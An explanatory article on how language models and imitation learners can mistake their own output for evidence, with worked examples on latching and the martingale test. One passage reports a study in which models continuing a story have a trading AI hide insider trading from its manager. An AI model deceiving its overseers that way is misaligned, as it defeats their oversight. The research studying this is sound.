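# How Sequence Models Mistake Their Own Output for Evidence

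## How a language model reads its own output

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, and they write by repeatedly picking a next piece, adding it to the passage, and computing the probabilities again. The model's input therefore includes both text from outside, such as a user's question or a document, and text the model has already produced, and both enter the computation in the same form.

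Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argued in *Shaking the foundations*, a report from the AI company DeepMind, that a model can be misled if it treats its own words as evidence about the world. It then counts an early guess as support for that same guess, and grows more certain without any new information. How much this happens depends on what a prediction is and how training shapes it.

### Tokens and the product rule

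A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, with "tickled" becoming "tick" and "led", and "echidna" becoming "ech", "id" and "na". Phuong and Hutter (2022) explain in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* why two simpler choices work badly. Single letters make the sequences very long, and whole words require a huge vocabulary that still has no entry for a new word.

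Write a text as a sequence of tokens x1, x2, …, xT. Its probability is then a product with one factor for each token:

P(x1, …, xT) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × P(x3 | x1, x2) × … × P(xT | x1, …, xT−1)

The upright bar means "given". The formula is the product rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over texts and so assumes nothing about language. A program that can give the probability of the next token from all the tokens before it therefore assigns a probability to every possible text.

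These factors are hard to estimate. Counting how often one phrase follows another soon fails because most phrases are too rare. When Williamson wrote his notes, for example, a Google search found no page containing "tickled an echidna". Current models instead use a transformer, a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens and returns, at every position, a probability for each possible next token.

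Each factor is conditioned on all the preceding text, and the formula doesn't record who wrote that text. Ortega and colleagues point out that a single sequence predictor treats all its symbols uniformly, whether it produced or received them. Chat systems insert markers to show whose turn it is, but these markers are also tokens, and their effect depends on training.

### Training on other people's text

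Developers train a model on a very large collection of existing text. At each position, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the penalty, called the log-loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. In base 2, the penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, about 0.29 bits for 0.82, and about 2.47 bits for 0.18. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, which are its internal numbers, in small steps that lower the average penalty.

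On average, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. If texts with a certain beginning continue with "tea" 70 per cent of the time, giving "tea" a probability higher or lower than 0.7 raises the average penalty. Some penalty remains even when the probabilities match, and Williamson identifies it with the entropy of the text, the part that no predictor can foresee.

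During training, the model always continues from the true text, never from its own guess. If the text is "she poured the tea" and the model, given "she poured the", puts most of its probability on "wine", it receives a high penalty, but its next prediction still starts from "she poured the tea". *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) traces this method, called teacher forcing, to Williams and Zipser in 1989. It also saves time, since the network can use the true text to make its predictions for all positions at once.

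A model at this stage is a raw predictor. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, which can change how it responds to text, including its own. Claims about the raw predictor may therefore not apply to the assistant.

### Writing one token at a time

As *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes, a model receives the true preceding text in training, but in use, when no true text exists to supply the next token, it receives the prompt and its own output so far. The network computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, either at random in proportion to those probabilities or by taking the most likely. The software appends that token to the text and repeats the process, called autoregressive generation, until it picks a special token that marks the end. Each token depends on the one before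 it, so generating n tokens takes n passes through the network, which is why, as Williamson notes, output tokens usually cost customers more than input tokens.

The procedure is decades older than today's networks. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, composed English-like sentences from books. He opened a book at a random page, read until he found the last word he had written down, and copied the word after it. He then repeated the search with the word he had just copied.

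When a language model samples a word, the text contains that word but not its probability. If "burgers" and "tacos" each had a probability of 0.5, the chosen word looks the same as it would if the model had been certain or a user had typed it. A network could in principle recompute the probabilities from the earlier text, but experiments are needed to show whether real models do so. Models are also trained on correct text but used on text that may contain mistakes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how this mismatch, known as exposure bias, can lead to a cascade of errors.

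A model's use of its own earlier output as input can be called self-conditioning. The term has a different technical meaning in diffusion models, which produce a whole text or image by removing noise in repeated passes. There it means that the network also receives its own previous estimate of the finished result as input. The technique comes from *Analog Bits* (2022), and *Loopholing All the Way* (Deschenaux, Ilieva and colleagues, 2026) bases an entire model on it.

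### Prediction as inference about a hidden variable

Suppose we have a collection of diaries in which people note what their café served for lunch each day. Half of the diarists eat at burger cafés, where nine lunches in ten are burgers and one is tacos. The other half eat at taco cafés, where the proportions are reversed. None of the diarists mention which kind of café they eat at.

The best probability a model can give each dish for the first entry is 0.5. Suppose that entry is "burgers". Nine in ten diaries that begin this way come from burger places, so the best probability for a second "burgers" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the second entry is also "burgers", the probability of a third rises to about 0.89. The average loss on the second entry would be 1 bit for a model that stayed at 0.5 and 0.68 bits for one that used the first entry. Training therefore pushes the model towards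 using earlier entries, even without explicit information that there are two kinds of café.

The kind of café is a hidden variable: it shaped the text but does not appear in it. With θ for the hidden variable, the calculation has the general form

P(next token | text so far) = sum over θ of P(next token | θ, text so far) × P(θ | text so far)

The last factor is the probability of each value of θ given the text. For language models, Ortega and colleagues let θ stand for any information that the writer had and the model lacks, such as the writer's intention or emotional state. A model is trained to fit the left-hand side directly instead of computing the sum, but a good fit gives the same numbers. In this sense, a good predictor behaves as if it inferred who is writing, about what, and with what knowledge.

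*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the idea to explain why a model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Documents stay on one subject, so a model that predicts them well must infer the subject from the opening lines, and it does the same with a prompt. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that this adaptation follows from next-token training itself, especially when the training data mix many sources.

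*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an experiment in which a small network learned to represent what kind of author had written a text. Andreas generated 10,000 short documents by three kinds of author. One kind believed a set A of statements, another believed a different set B, and the third believed both sets. He trained the network on the documents without author labels. A linear readout of its internal state at the fifth token of a new document identified the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy. The data were artificial and designed to make authorship useful to track. Andreas also gave an informal example from a version of GPT-3, a real model of the time. The model completed a story about a physicist with the correct prediction that a bowling ball and a leaf fall equally fast in a vacuum. When the story instead described someone who had never seen the demonstration,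 the model wrote that this person expected the ball to land first.

More recent evidence comes from inside larger models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models long strings of letters generated by random processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a string would keep a running probability for each hidden state. A linear readout recovered these probabilities from the models' internal activity, with a fit (R², where 1 is perfect) that peaked between 0.83 and 0.99 across models and processes. Overwriting this part of the activity with an unrelated value made the models' predictions much worse, so the models were using it. However, the study covered only processes that the models already predicted well, and in the main test model the predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to settle.

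Language models often update in the right direction but by the wrong amount. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models 100 flips of a coin with unknown bias, one at a time, and had them predict the next flip. After h heads in t flips, the ideal probability of heads is (1 + h) / (2 + t), so three heads in four flips give 0.67. The models usually moved towards the right side, but smaller ones tended to stay too close to 0.5 and larger ones frequently became far too confident. The test did not cover models reading their own output, but a model that overreacts to real evidence may well overreact to its own words too.

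Language models can now recover a considerable amount about a writer from ordinary prose. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference and never made public. From a single review, without web access or a list of candidates, the model named the right person 55 per cent of the time. Accuracy depends on how familiar the model is with the writer. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, got under 2 per cent right for writers it reported not knowing at all. The researchers asked for the name outright, so the result shows that the information is available to the model, but not how much of it influences the model when it simply continues a text.

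### When the model is the writer

Andreas describes what changes when the text comes from the model instead of somebody else. Suppose the model has produced "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then happens to draw "sentient". A plausible continuation must now fit an author who believes that rutabagas have feelings. Before the draw, the model wasn't committed to any set of beliefs, and a random choice supplied one. The central question is therefore what information text carries when the model wrote it.

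In the diary example, the answer depends on what the diary is for. Suppose the model writes a diary from scratch and, at even odds, first draws "burgers". By the same arithmetic as before, the probability of "burgers" on the second day is 0.82. This is right for fiction, since 82 per cent of diaries that begin with burgers have burgers again on the second day. But suppose someone wants to know what a real café around the corner serves, and the model has no information about it. The first draw was random, so the chance that the café is a burger place is still 0.5, and a model that now puts it at 0.9 has wrongly treated its own draw as evidence.

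Ortega and colleagues open their report with an imagined conversation between a customer and a fast-food assistant. The customer asks what is on the menu, and the assistant answers cheeseburgers. The customer says that it is tacos, and the assistant agrees, but when asked again it answers cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it a second time and it agrees, then gives the same answer when asked a third time. In their account, this happens because the assistant's own sentences entered its context as ordinary evidence. They call this error self-delusion and propose to fix it by treating a model's own tokens as interventions (written with a "do-operator"), which provide no evidence about the menu.

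Three mechanisms could produce such an exchange. In wrong inference, the model draws a conclusion about the menu from a word it picked itself, as if someone who had read the menu had written that word. In faithful continuation, the model correctly predicts how a document with this beginning would continue, errors included, and writes that. In unfamiliar context, the model's own errors have made the text unlike its training data, so its predictions are poor.

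The menu conversation is not a clear case of wrong inference. By the third question the assistant has asserted cheeseburgers twice and tacos twice, and the customer has asserted tacos twice, so a model that added up the assertions would answer tacos. But cheeseburgers has followed the question every time, so a model that continued this pattern would answer cheeseburgers. Wrong inference could still be at work if the model gave more weight to the assistant's unprompted answers than to its concessions to the customer.

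## Mistaking one's own action for evidence

The menu conversation has several possible causes, so it can't show the effect of wrong inference alone. Ortega and colleagues isolate the error in a two-box game small enough to work out by hand.

### The prize and the frog

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of many such games, each giving only the box the expert opened and what was inside. The position of the prize, θ, is therefore a hidden variable.

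The model does well as a predictor. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, which is correct because the expert never opens the wrong box.

Now suppose the model plays the game itself, with no expert and no information about the prize. It still gives each box a probability of 1/2, so it picks one at random, say box 1, and then predicts what is inside. In all its records the opened box contained the prize, so it again predicts a prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. But a random pick finds the prize only half the time, so the right probability is 1/2. In the other half of its games the model finds a frog, which it had given a probability of zero.

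The records are accurate and the model fits them perfectly. They show what happens when an expert who knows the prize's location opens a box, but the model uses them to predict what happens when someone who doesn't know it opens one. More records wouldn't help, because they would all come from an expert who knew. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a hidden variable of this kind biases the imitator no matter how much data it has or how flexible its network is.

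*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives a more practical version. An expert trades shares successfully with the help of something that isn't in the record, such as a private data source. A model trains on the trades and their results. When it later trades by itself, without the private source, it predicts a profit whatever trade it makes.

### Conditioning and intervening

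Statisticians distinguish between seeing an event and causing it. A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down with a finger is not, even though the reading is the same. Conditioning on a gives P(θ | a), the probability of θ given that a happened in the usual way, as when the barometer falls on its own. Intervening on a gives P(θ | do(a)), the probability of θ given that someone set a regardless of its usual causes, as when a finger pushes the needle.

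The prize's position determines which box the expert opens, but the model picks its box at random. The do-operator represents this difference by cutting the link from θ to the action and leaving everything else in place. The model's pick then carries no information about the prize, so P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2. The probability that the model finds the prize is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

Once the box is open and its contents, o, are visible, the two calculations look like this:

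Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we divide each result by the sum of the results over all values of θ to get probabilities. The lines differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were the case. This factor belongs in the calculation when the expert acted, but not when the model acted without knowing θ.

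A model that treats its action as an intervention still uses the action to interpret what follows. The action appears in P(o | θ, a) because the model can learn from a frog where the prize is only if it knows which box it opened. Ortega and colleagues give the general rule that one can learn from the effects of one's actions but not from the actions themselves. They compare this with the brain, which sends the sensory system a copy of its commands to the muscles so that the sensory system doesn't mistake the body's own movements for outside events. Some researchers think this is why people can't tickle themselves.

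### The Bayesian control rule

This argument predates today's language models. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, imagine a statistician who fits a model to data and uses it to simulate more. She wouldn't add the simulated data to her evidence, because they only reflect what the model already assumed. But if the source of the real data responds to her simulated figures with new ones, she has to use the simulated figures to interpret the response. She still mustn't count them as evidence about the source, so the correct calculation uses the intervening formula above.

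Ortega and Braun use this to derive the Bayesian control rule for an agent acting in an unknown environment. The designer supplies a list of possible environments and, for each one, an expert that behaves well in it. The agent gives each environment a weight and changes the weights only when an observation arrives. To act, it draws one environment at random according to the weights and does what the matching expert would do. This is the same procedure as Thompson sampling, a well-known method for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. Ortega and colleagues note that the method, which people often use as a rule of thumb, follows from first principles through the causal argument.

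A small simulation compared this rule with an agent that also updates on its own actions. There were two possible environments. In the first, the observation was 1 with probability 0.6, and the matching expert chose action 1 with probability 0.9. In the second, these probabilities applied to 0 instead. The agent that followed the Bayesian control rule always found the right expert. The agent that updated on its own actions sometimes settled on the wrong one, because a single action outweighed five observations that pointed the other way. An observation of 1 multiplied the odds in favour of the first environment by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, while an action of 1 multiplied them by 0.9/0.1 = 9.

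A longer treatment, *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008), proves that the rule converges to the right expert's behaviour when the list of environments is finite and two conditions hold. First, the evidence for and against each environment must not vary too much from one run to another. Second, if two environments look the same to an agent that behaves well in one of them, good behaviour must be the same in both. Otherwise the agent could keep acting as if it were in the wrong environment and never meet anything that contradicts this. So besides removing false evidence, identifying the right environment requires actions whose effects differ between the possible environments.

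### One failed pull

The two-box game ends after one move. To show what happens over many moves, Ortega and colleagues use a multi-armed bandit, a slot machine with several levers, or arms, that pay out at different rates. Theirs has five arms. The best arm, θ, pays out with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model imitates the expert for twenty rounds without knowing which arm is best.

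Their report prints sample runs from this game. The arithmetic below isn't in it, but needs only the numbers just given. At the start, each arm has a probability of 0.20 of being the best. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. Conditioning multiplies three factors for each arm:

Arm 3: 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030

Each other arm: 0.20 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015

The five results add up to 0.090, so the probability that arm 3 is best becomes 0.030/0.090 = 0.33. A pull that failed has made arm 3 look better. Intervening leaves out the middle factor:

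Arm 3: 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05

Each other arm: 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15

These add up to 0.65, and the probability for arm 3 falls to 0.05/0.65 = 0.08.

The effect is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the probability that arm 3 is best divided by the probability that any one other arm is best. A failed pull of arm 3 divides these odds by 3, because the best arm fails a quarter of the time and the others fail three quarters of the time. But the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, so a model that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies the odds by 6. Each failed pull therefore doubles the odds. If the model keeps pulling arm 3 without success, the probability it assigns to that arm being best changes as follows.

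| Failed pulls in a row | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.001 |

The best arm fails five times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, while any other arm does so about one time in four. Even so, conditioning gives the arm that failed five times a probability of 0.89. This would be correct if an expert who knows the best arm had made the choices, because the expert must have a good reason to keep returning to a failing arm. But the model made these choices by repeating itself, without any such reason.

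### The sample runs

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. When the model conditioned on its own pulls, it settled on arm 3 in one run, arm 1 in another and arm 2 in the third. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early, then moved to arm 1 in all three runs.

In the run that settled on arm 3, the model pulled that arm nineteen times, and fourteen of those pulls failed. Applying the intervening formula to the same history gives a probability of about 1 in 66,000 that arm 3 is best.

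The run that settled on arm 2 is more revealing, because the model did try the right arm. In the first nine rounds it pulled arm 2 five times, and two of those pulls paid. In round ten it pulled arm 1, which paid. After those ten rounds, conditioning gives arm 2 a 98 per cent probability of being best. Intervening gives it under 5 per cent, and gives 41 per cent each to arm 1 and arm 4, which had also paid on its only pull. The model went back to arm 2 in nine of the last ten rounds.

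Two of the conditioning runs are more repetitive than the stated numbers make likely. Even a model certain that arm 3 was best should pull it only 60 per cent of the time, as the expert would, so the chance of pulling it eighteen times in a row, as the model did, is about 1 in 10,000. The program behind the printed runs may have favoured the leading arm more strongly than the formula does. The runs illustrate the pattern well, but they aren't a reliable guide to how quickly the model locks in.

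### When an early choice locks in

Researchers call this repetition of an early action "latching". In the bandit example, four pulls of a wrong arm produce three failures and one payout on average. Under conditioning, each failure multiplies the arm's odds against the best arm by 6 × 1/3 = 2, and each payout multiplies them by 6 × 3 = 18. The four pulls together therefore multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 × 18 = 144, or about 3.5 per pull. Under intervention, the same four pulls divide the odds by 9.

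A wrong arm latches if the factor from the action is larger than the average factor by which the outcomes count against the arm. Here the action contributes a factor of 6 and the outcomes divide by only about 1.7 per pull, so a wrong arm latches. If the best arm paid out with probability q and the others with probability 1 − q, a model that kept pulling one wrong arm would stay latched until q reached about 0.90. The actual model sometimes pulls other arms, which adds some evidence against the latched arm and lowers this limit to about 0.86.

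The condition also implies that a better expert makes the delusion worse. If the expert picked the best arm 90 per cent of the time, the action factor would be 36 instead of 6. At 30 per cent, it would be about 1.7, roughly where latching stops. If the expert chose at random, the factor would be 1, and conditioning and intervening would agree.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested a five-arm game of this kind across a wide range of error rates for both the expert and the feedback. In each setting, one learner counted its own past pulls as if the expert had made them, and another treated them as interventions. Both could use the whole history of pulls and feedback. The researchers ran each game for 2,000 steps, averaged the results over 100 trials, and checked whether the learner still made clearly more mistakes than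 the expert.

The learner that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert in every setting where the feedback carried any information. The learner that conditioned on its pulls matched the expert in some settings and failed in others, and a small change in either error rate could turn success into failure. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random at the start and repeated it for the whole game despite 2,000 steps of feedback, so it chose the right arm in one game out of five.

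The latching condition could explain the sharp boundary. If each pull of a wrong arm multiplies its odds by 1.01 on average, the odds grow by a factor of several hundred million over 2,000 pulls. If each pull multiplies them by 0.99, they shrink to about two billionths of their starting value. A tiny difference in the settings can therefore reverse the outcome. The condition also fits their finding that the conditioning learner coped with a wider range of feedback errors when the expert made more mistakes.

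The learners in this game were formulas, not trained networks. Swamy and colleagues calculated the two posteriors exactly and had each learner act on one of them. Because the learners differ in nothing else, the game isolates the mechanism well, but it doesn't show that a trained network makes the same mistake.

Their other experiments did use networks. In one, a simulated robot had to run at a target speed that the expert knew, while the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow. A network that copied recorded expert behaviour (behaviour cloning) performed worse when it saw the last five time steps than when it saw only the current one. A network that also learned from the expert's corrections to its own runs showed no such sharp decline. Latching would explain this, and the researchers cite similar reports from self-driving cars, where imitators repeated their last steering,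 braking or acceleration. But a cloned robot also reaches positions that the expert never visited, and training on its own runs fixes that problem too. The robot results are therefore consistent with wrong inference but don't establish it as the cause.

Swamy and colleagues also prove bounds on how far a learner can fall behind the expert on average. For a learner trained on its own runs, the bound depends only on the errors that remain in the long run. For one trained only on the expert's records, the bound adds up all errors from the start, so the effect of early mistakes may never fade. Their worst-case example is a cliff that the learner can fall off but never climb back up. The example has no hidden variable, so it concerns irreversible mistakes, and we can learn little from it about self-delusion.

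### From levers to words

For language, Ortega and colleagues consider a text of four words. A user writes x1, the model writes x2, the user writes x3, and the model has to predict x4. As before, θ is whatever the writers of the training text knew and the model doesn't. If a user had written x2 as well, the right calculation would be

P(θ | x1, x2, x3) ∝ P(θ) × P(x1 | θ) × P(x2 | θ, x1) × P(x3 | θ, x1, x2)

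Since the model wrote x2 itself, the right calculation is

P(θ | x1, do(x2), x3) ∝ P(θ) × P(x1 | θ) × P(x3 | θ, x1, x2)

The missing factor is the probability that an informed writer would have chosen x2. The café example from the previous section shows the effect of leaving it out. Suppose a user asks what the café around the corner serves, and the model, which has no information, happens to write "burgers". The user then replies that they had tacos there yesterday. Tacos make up one lunch in ten at a burger café and nine in ten at a taco café, so the probability that this is a burger café should fall from 0.5 to 0.1. But if the model counts its own "burgers" as if a customer had reported it, that cancels out the user's report, the only real evidence in the conversation, and the probability stays at 0.5.

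*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* illustrates the same problem with a claim about authorship. A model writes that Maxwell is the author of a text, then receives that claim as input at the next step. If it treats the claim as evidence about facts it cannot observe, it will continue as though somebody had established that Maxwell was the author.

In a bandit game, the player gets feedback after every action. When a language model writes a long answer, it usually gets no outside input after the prompt. If it treated all its own words as interventions, its probabilities for θ would stay the same from the first word to the last. This is correct for a factual question, but it would make a story inconsistent. The café model would write burgers or tacos at even odds every day, and the resulting diary would fit neither kind of café.

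Telling the two uses apart also gives the network more to learn. Ortega and colleagues advise treating a word the model wrote and the same word from a user as two different symbols. With only two possible words, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 texts of length three. If each word can also be either an action or an observation, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the model has to learn the right prediction for each. The text used to train a raw predictor doesn't show the right predictions after the model's own words, since other people wrote all of it. They propose a training method called counterfactual teaching, in which an expert shows what they would have done at each point of the model's own attempt.

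Asking a model for a good outcome can cause the same error. Suppose someone trains a model on the records of many traders, including their profits, and then asks for the actions of a trader who made a large profit. The model will favor what traders did in rising markets, because large profits were common then. But asking for a profit doesn't make the market rise. In the causal account, choosing a goal is an action, so it provides no evidence about the hidden state of the world.

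*Scrutinizing the foundations* (Esanu, in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, 2024) compares self-delusion with Wittgenstein's problem of following a rule, arguing that somebody who only copies an expert's actions, without the reasons for them, cannot tell a correct action from an incorrect one. Esanu suggests that language models could drift towards a "private language" in a weak sense, one that departs further from human usage as models retrain on their own text. This is an argument by analogy, and her main example, a chatbot that lists Wittgenstein as the author of a book about him, could equally be a gap in the model's knowledge.

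### Where the delusion disappears

The account requires a hidden variable that affects the expert's choice. If the model in the two-box game could see where the prize was, it would open the right box, and conditioning and intervening would give the same prediction. If the expert's choice did not depend on the hidden variable, P(a | θ) would be the same for every θ and would drop out of the calculation. When a model continues a calculation whose every step is on the page, little is hidden, so any mistakes it makes need another explanation.

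The delusion also shrinks when the observations are informative. Ortega and colleagues expect this to make the difference between the two calculations negligible in many practical settings. Suppose the prompt in the café example includes a review that makes it 99 per cent certain that this is a burger café, and the model then happens to write "tacos". Conditioning on that word lowers the probability only to 92 per cent, whereas without the review it would have fallen from 50 to 10 per cent. We should therefore expect self-delusion mainly where the prompt leaves the answer open, as with obscure facts, ambiguous requests or a user's unstated intentions.

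Finally, predicting the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what. Suppose that both boxes start out empty and that opening a box places the prize in it. The records would look the same as before, since every opened box would still contain a prize. But now the model's own pick determines where the prize is, so it is right to be certain. Ortega and Braun make the general point that two causal models can assign the same probability to every observation and still predict different results for an intervention. A next-token predictor learns only the probabilities of texts, which aren't enough to determine which of the two causal stories is true.

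Language contains both kinds of case, often in the same answer. When a model writes "let n be an even number" or names a character Anna, its words make that true, and every later sentence should be consistent with it. But writing that a treaty dates from 1815 does not change the treaty's actual date.

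## Why next-token training rewards staying on a committed line

Self-delusion is one reason a model might become more committed to its early guesses. Another is that writers seldom abandon what they have just said, and a model that predicts their text well learns this pattern. The second reason would remain even if the model fitted its training text perfectly.

### What follows an assertion

People who write that a treaty dates from 1815 usually follow it with things that fit 1815, such as which war had just ended. Few go on to write that the date was wrong, because writers normally fix the mistakes they notice before anyone reads the text. Published text therefore usually contains only the corrected sentence.

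Suppose that of 100 texts that date the treaty to 1815, 97 stay with that date and 3 retract it. A model that assigns these probabilities has an average log-loss of 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit for a model that gives even odds to staying and retracting. Training therefore pushes the model towards staying with 1815, whatever the treaty's true date. If the true date is 1814, most texts that give 1815 come from writers who believed it and continue to use it. A model may have plenty of evidence for 1814 from other texts and still correctly predict that this one will continue with 1815.

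Retractions are more common in text with several speakers, such as forum threads, but there they usually follow someone else's objection. A long answer from a language model is more like an article by one author, with no one else to object.

Part of the tendency may come from cruder associations between words. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, studied OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. They had it name a successful singer, born in New York, whose name starts with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the model could produce Elton John, who was born in England. Adding a sentence saying that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made Elton John more likely, because he wrote songs for that film. The added sentence is no reason to choose him, but his name and the film occur together in the training text. Sun and colleagues suggest that runs of false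 statements grow in the same way, each one strengthening the association with the next. They offer this as an intuitive account and did not test it separately.

### From the claim to the writer

A sentence is also evidence about the person who wrote it. Suppose that nine writers in ten are careful and make errors in 2 per cent of their sentences, while the tenth is careless and makes errors in 20 per cent. Before we read anything, we should expect an error in 3.8 per cent of sentences. If the first sentence contains an error, the probability that the writer is careless rises from 10 to 53 per cent, and the probability of an error in the next sentence rises to 11.5 per cent.

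An ideal predictor treats its own errors like errors in any other text. It may have given the right answer a higher probability and sampled the wrong one by chance, but a document that starts with an error is more likely to contain others, so the predictor gives later errors a higher probability. The first error is evidence about the quality of the whole text, so a mistake about a treaty could make a later mistake about chemistry more likely.

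The same inference applies to a writer's aims. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) had two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, continue a story in which a manager asks Alpha, a trading system that has traded on inside information, whether it had such information. Telling the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise quarterly returns made them more likely to conceal it. With positively phrased questions, concealment rose by 12 percentage points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when it protected the gains. When concealment forfeited the gains, a trader who cared only about returns should have become more honest, but the objective still raised concealment by 3 and 4 points.

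One explanation is that profit-driven traders in stories usually hide things, and the models continued the character more than they worked out its interests. But the comparison was exploratory, and Shkolnikov's checks suggest that the models did not reliably recognize the downsides of concealment.

### Flipping an imaginary coin

A coin-flip example shows exactly how commitment grows. If a predictor treats every value of a coin's bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely, its ideal forecast for heads after h heads in t flips is (h + 1)/(t + 2), the formula *BayesBench* used as its yardstick. If the predictor instead generates the flips by sampling from its own forecasts, it starts at 1/2, and its forecast for heads rises to 2/3 after one head, 3/4 after two in a row and 4/5 after three.

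On average, the forecast doesn't move. If the current forecast is p, the next flip is heads with probability p, which raises the forecast to (h + 2)/(t + 3). Otherwise it is tails, and the forecast falls to (h + 1)/(t + 3). The weighted average is

p × (h + 2)/(t + 3) + (1 − p) × (h + 1)/(t + 3) = (h + 1 + p)/(t + 3) = p

The last step uses h + 1 = p(t + 2). After the first flip, for example, p is 2/3 in half the runs and 1/3 in the other half, which averages to 1/2.

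In each run, the forecast moves at first and then settles. A single flip shifts it by less than 1/(t + 3), so after 1,000 flips another one hardly matters. Across runs, every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely at that point. Only about one run in ten has between 450 and 550 heads, whereas a fair coin would almost always land in that range. After a run with 700 heads, the predictor's 95 per cent interval for the bias is 0.67 to 0.73, although it generated every flip itself.

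The early flips matter most. If the first flip is heads, the run settles on a bias towards heads three times out of four. The chance of starting with ten heads in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11 = 1/11, compared with 1/1,024 for a fair coin.

The model predicts correctly, and the sequences it generates have exactly the same statistics as those of a person who picks a coin with a random bias and flips it repeatedly.

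### The martingale test

Mathematicians call a series of forecasts a martingale if the expected next forecast always equals the present one. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this property to test whether language models learn from examples in their prompt as an ideal reasoner would. For data whose order carries no information, such as coin flips, the condition is

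P(next item | data so far) = P(item k places later | data so far), for every k

To compute the right-hand side, the researchers have the model fill in the items in between with its own samples, then average its forecasts over many such samples. The samples contain no new information, so they shouldn't change the average forecast. If they do, the model has learned something from its own output alone, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

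One example is a drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have reported their results. The company has a model invent results for the other 50 many times and uses the average to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model fails the test, its forecast for a patient can depend on how many other patients' results it invented first.

In the main experiment, models including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several of OpenAI's GPT models were given 50 flips of a coin that came up heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, then continued the sequence for 25 or 100 more flips. Most stayed within the range expected of an ideal predictor on the short continuations, with GPT-4 the main exception. The models left that range more often on the long ones. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the setting the researchers highlight. They conclude that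 the models' learning from examples is not Bayesian.

The long continuations are hard to interpret because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over a long sequence. At 1 per cent per step, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 63 per cent. Occasional errors could therefore produce the same failures as a model steadily treating its own output as evidence.

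A model can also pass the test and still grow more confident in its own guesses. The ideal coin predictor satisfies the condition exactly, yet in each run it becomes nearly certain of an arbitrary bias. The test detects shifts that many runs share, but commitment can shift each run in a different direction and leave the average unchanged.

Later work has narrowed the disagreement. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models break the condition but measure how much this raises log-loss. With 256 flips in the prompt and slight smoothing of the forecasts, the log-loss of Qwen2.5 models exceeded the ideal predictor's by only 0.020 bits (7B) and 0.011 bits (14B) per prediction. These figures may not hold for other models, since *BayesBench* found larger errors in some. They also come from predictions on a supplied history, and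 small errors could matter more when the model builds the history itself. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) attributes poor forecasts mainly to poor starting assumptions and finds the updating roughly right. Those assumptions matter a great deal when a model generates its own flips, because no real flips arrive to correct them.

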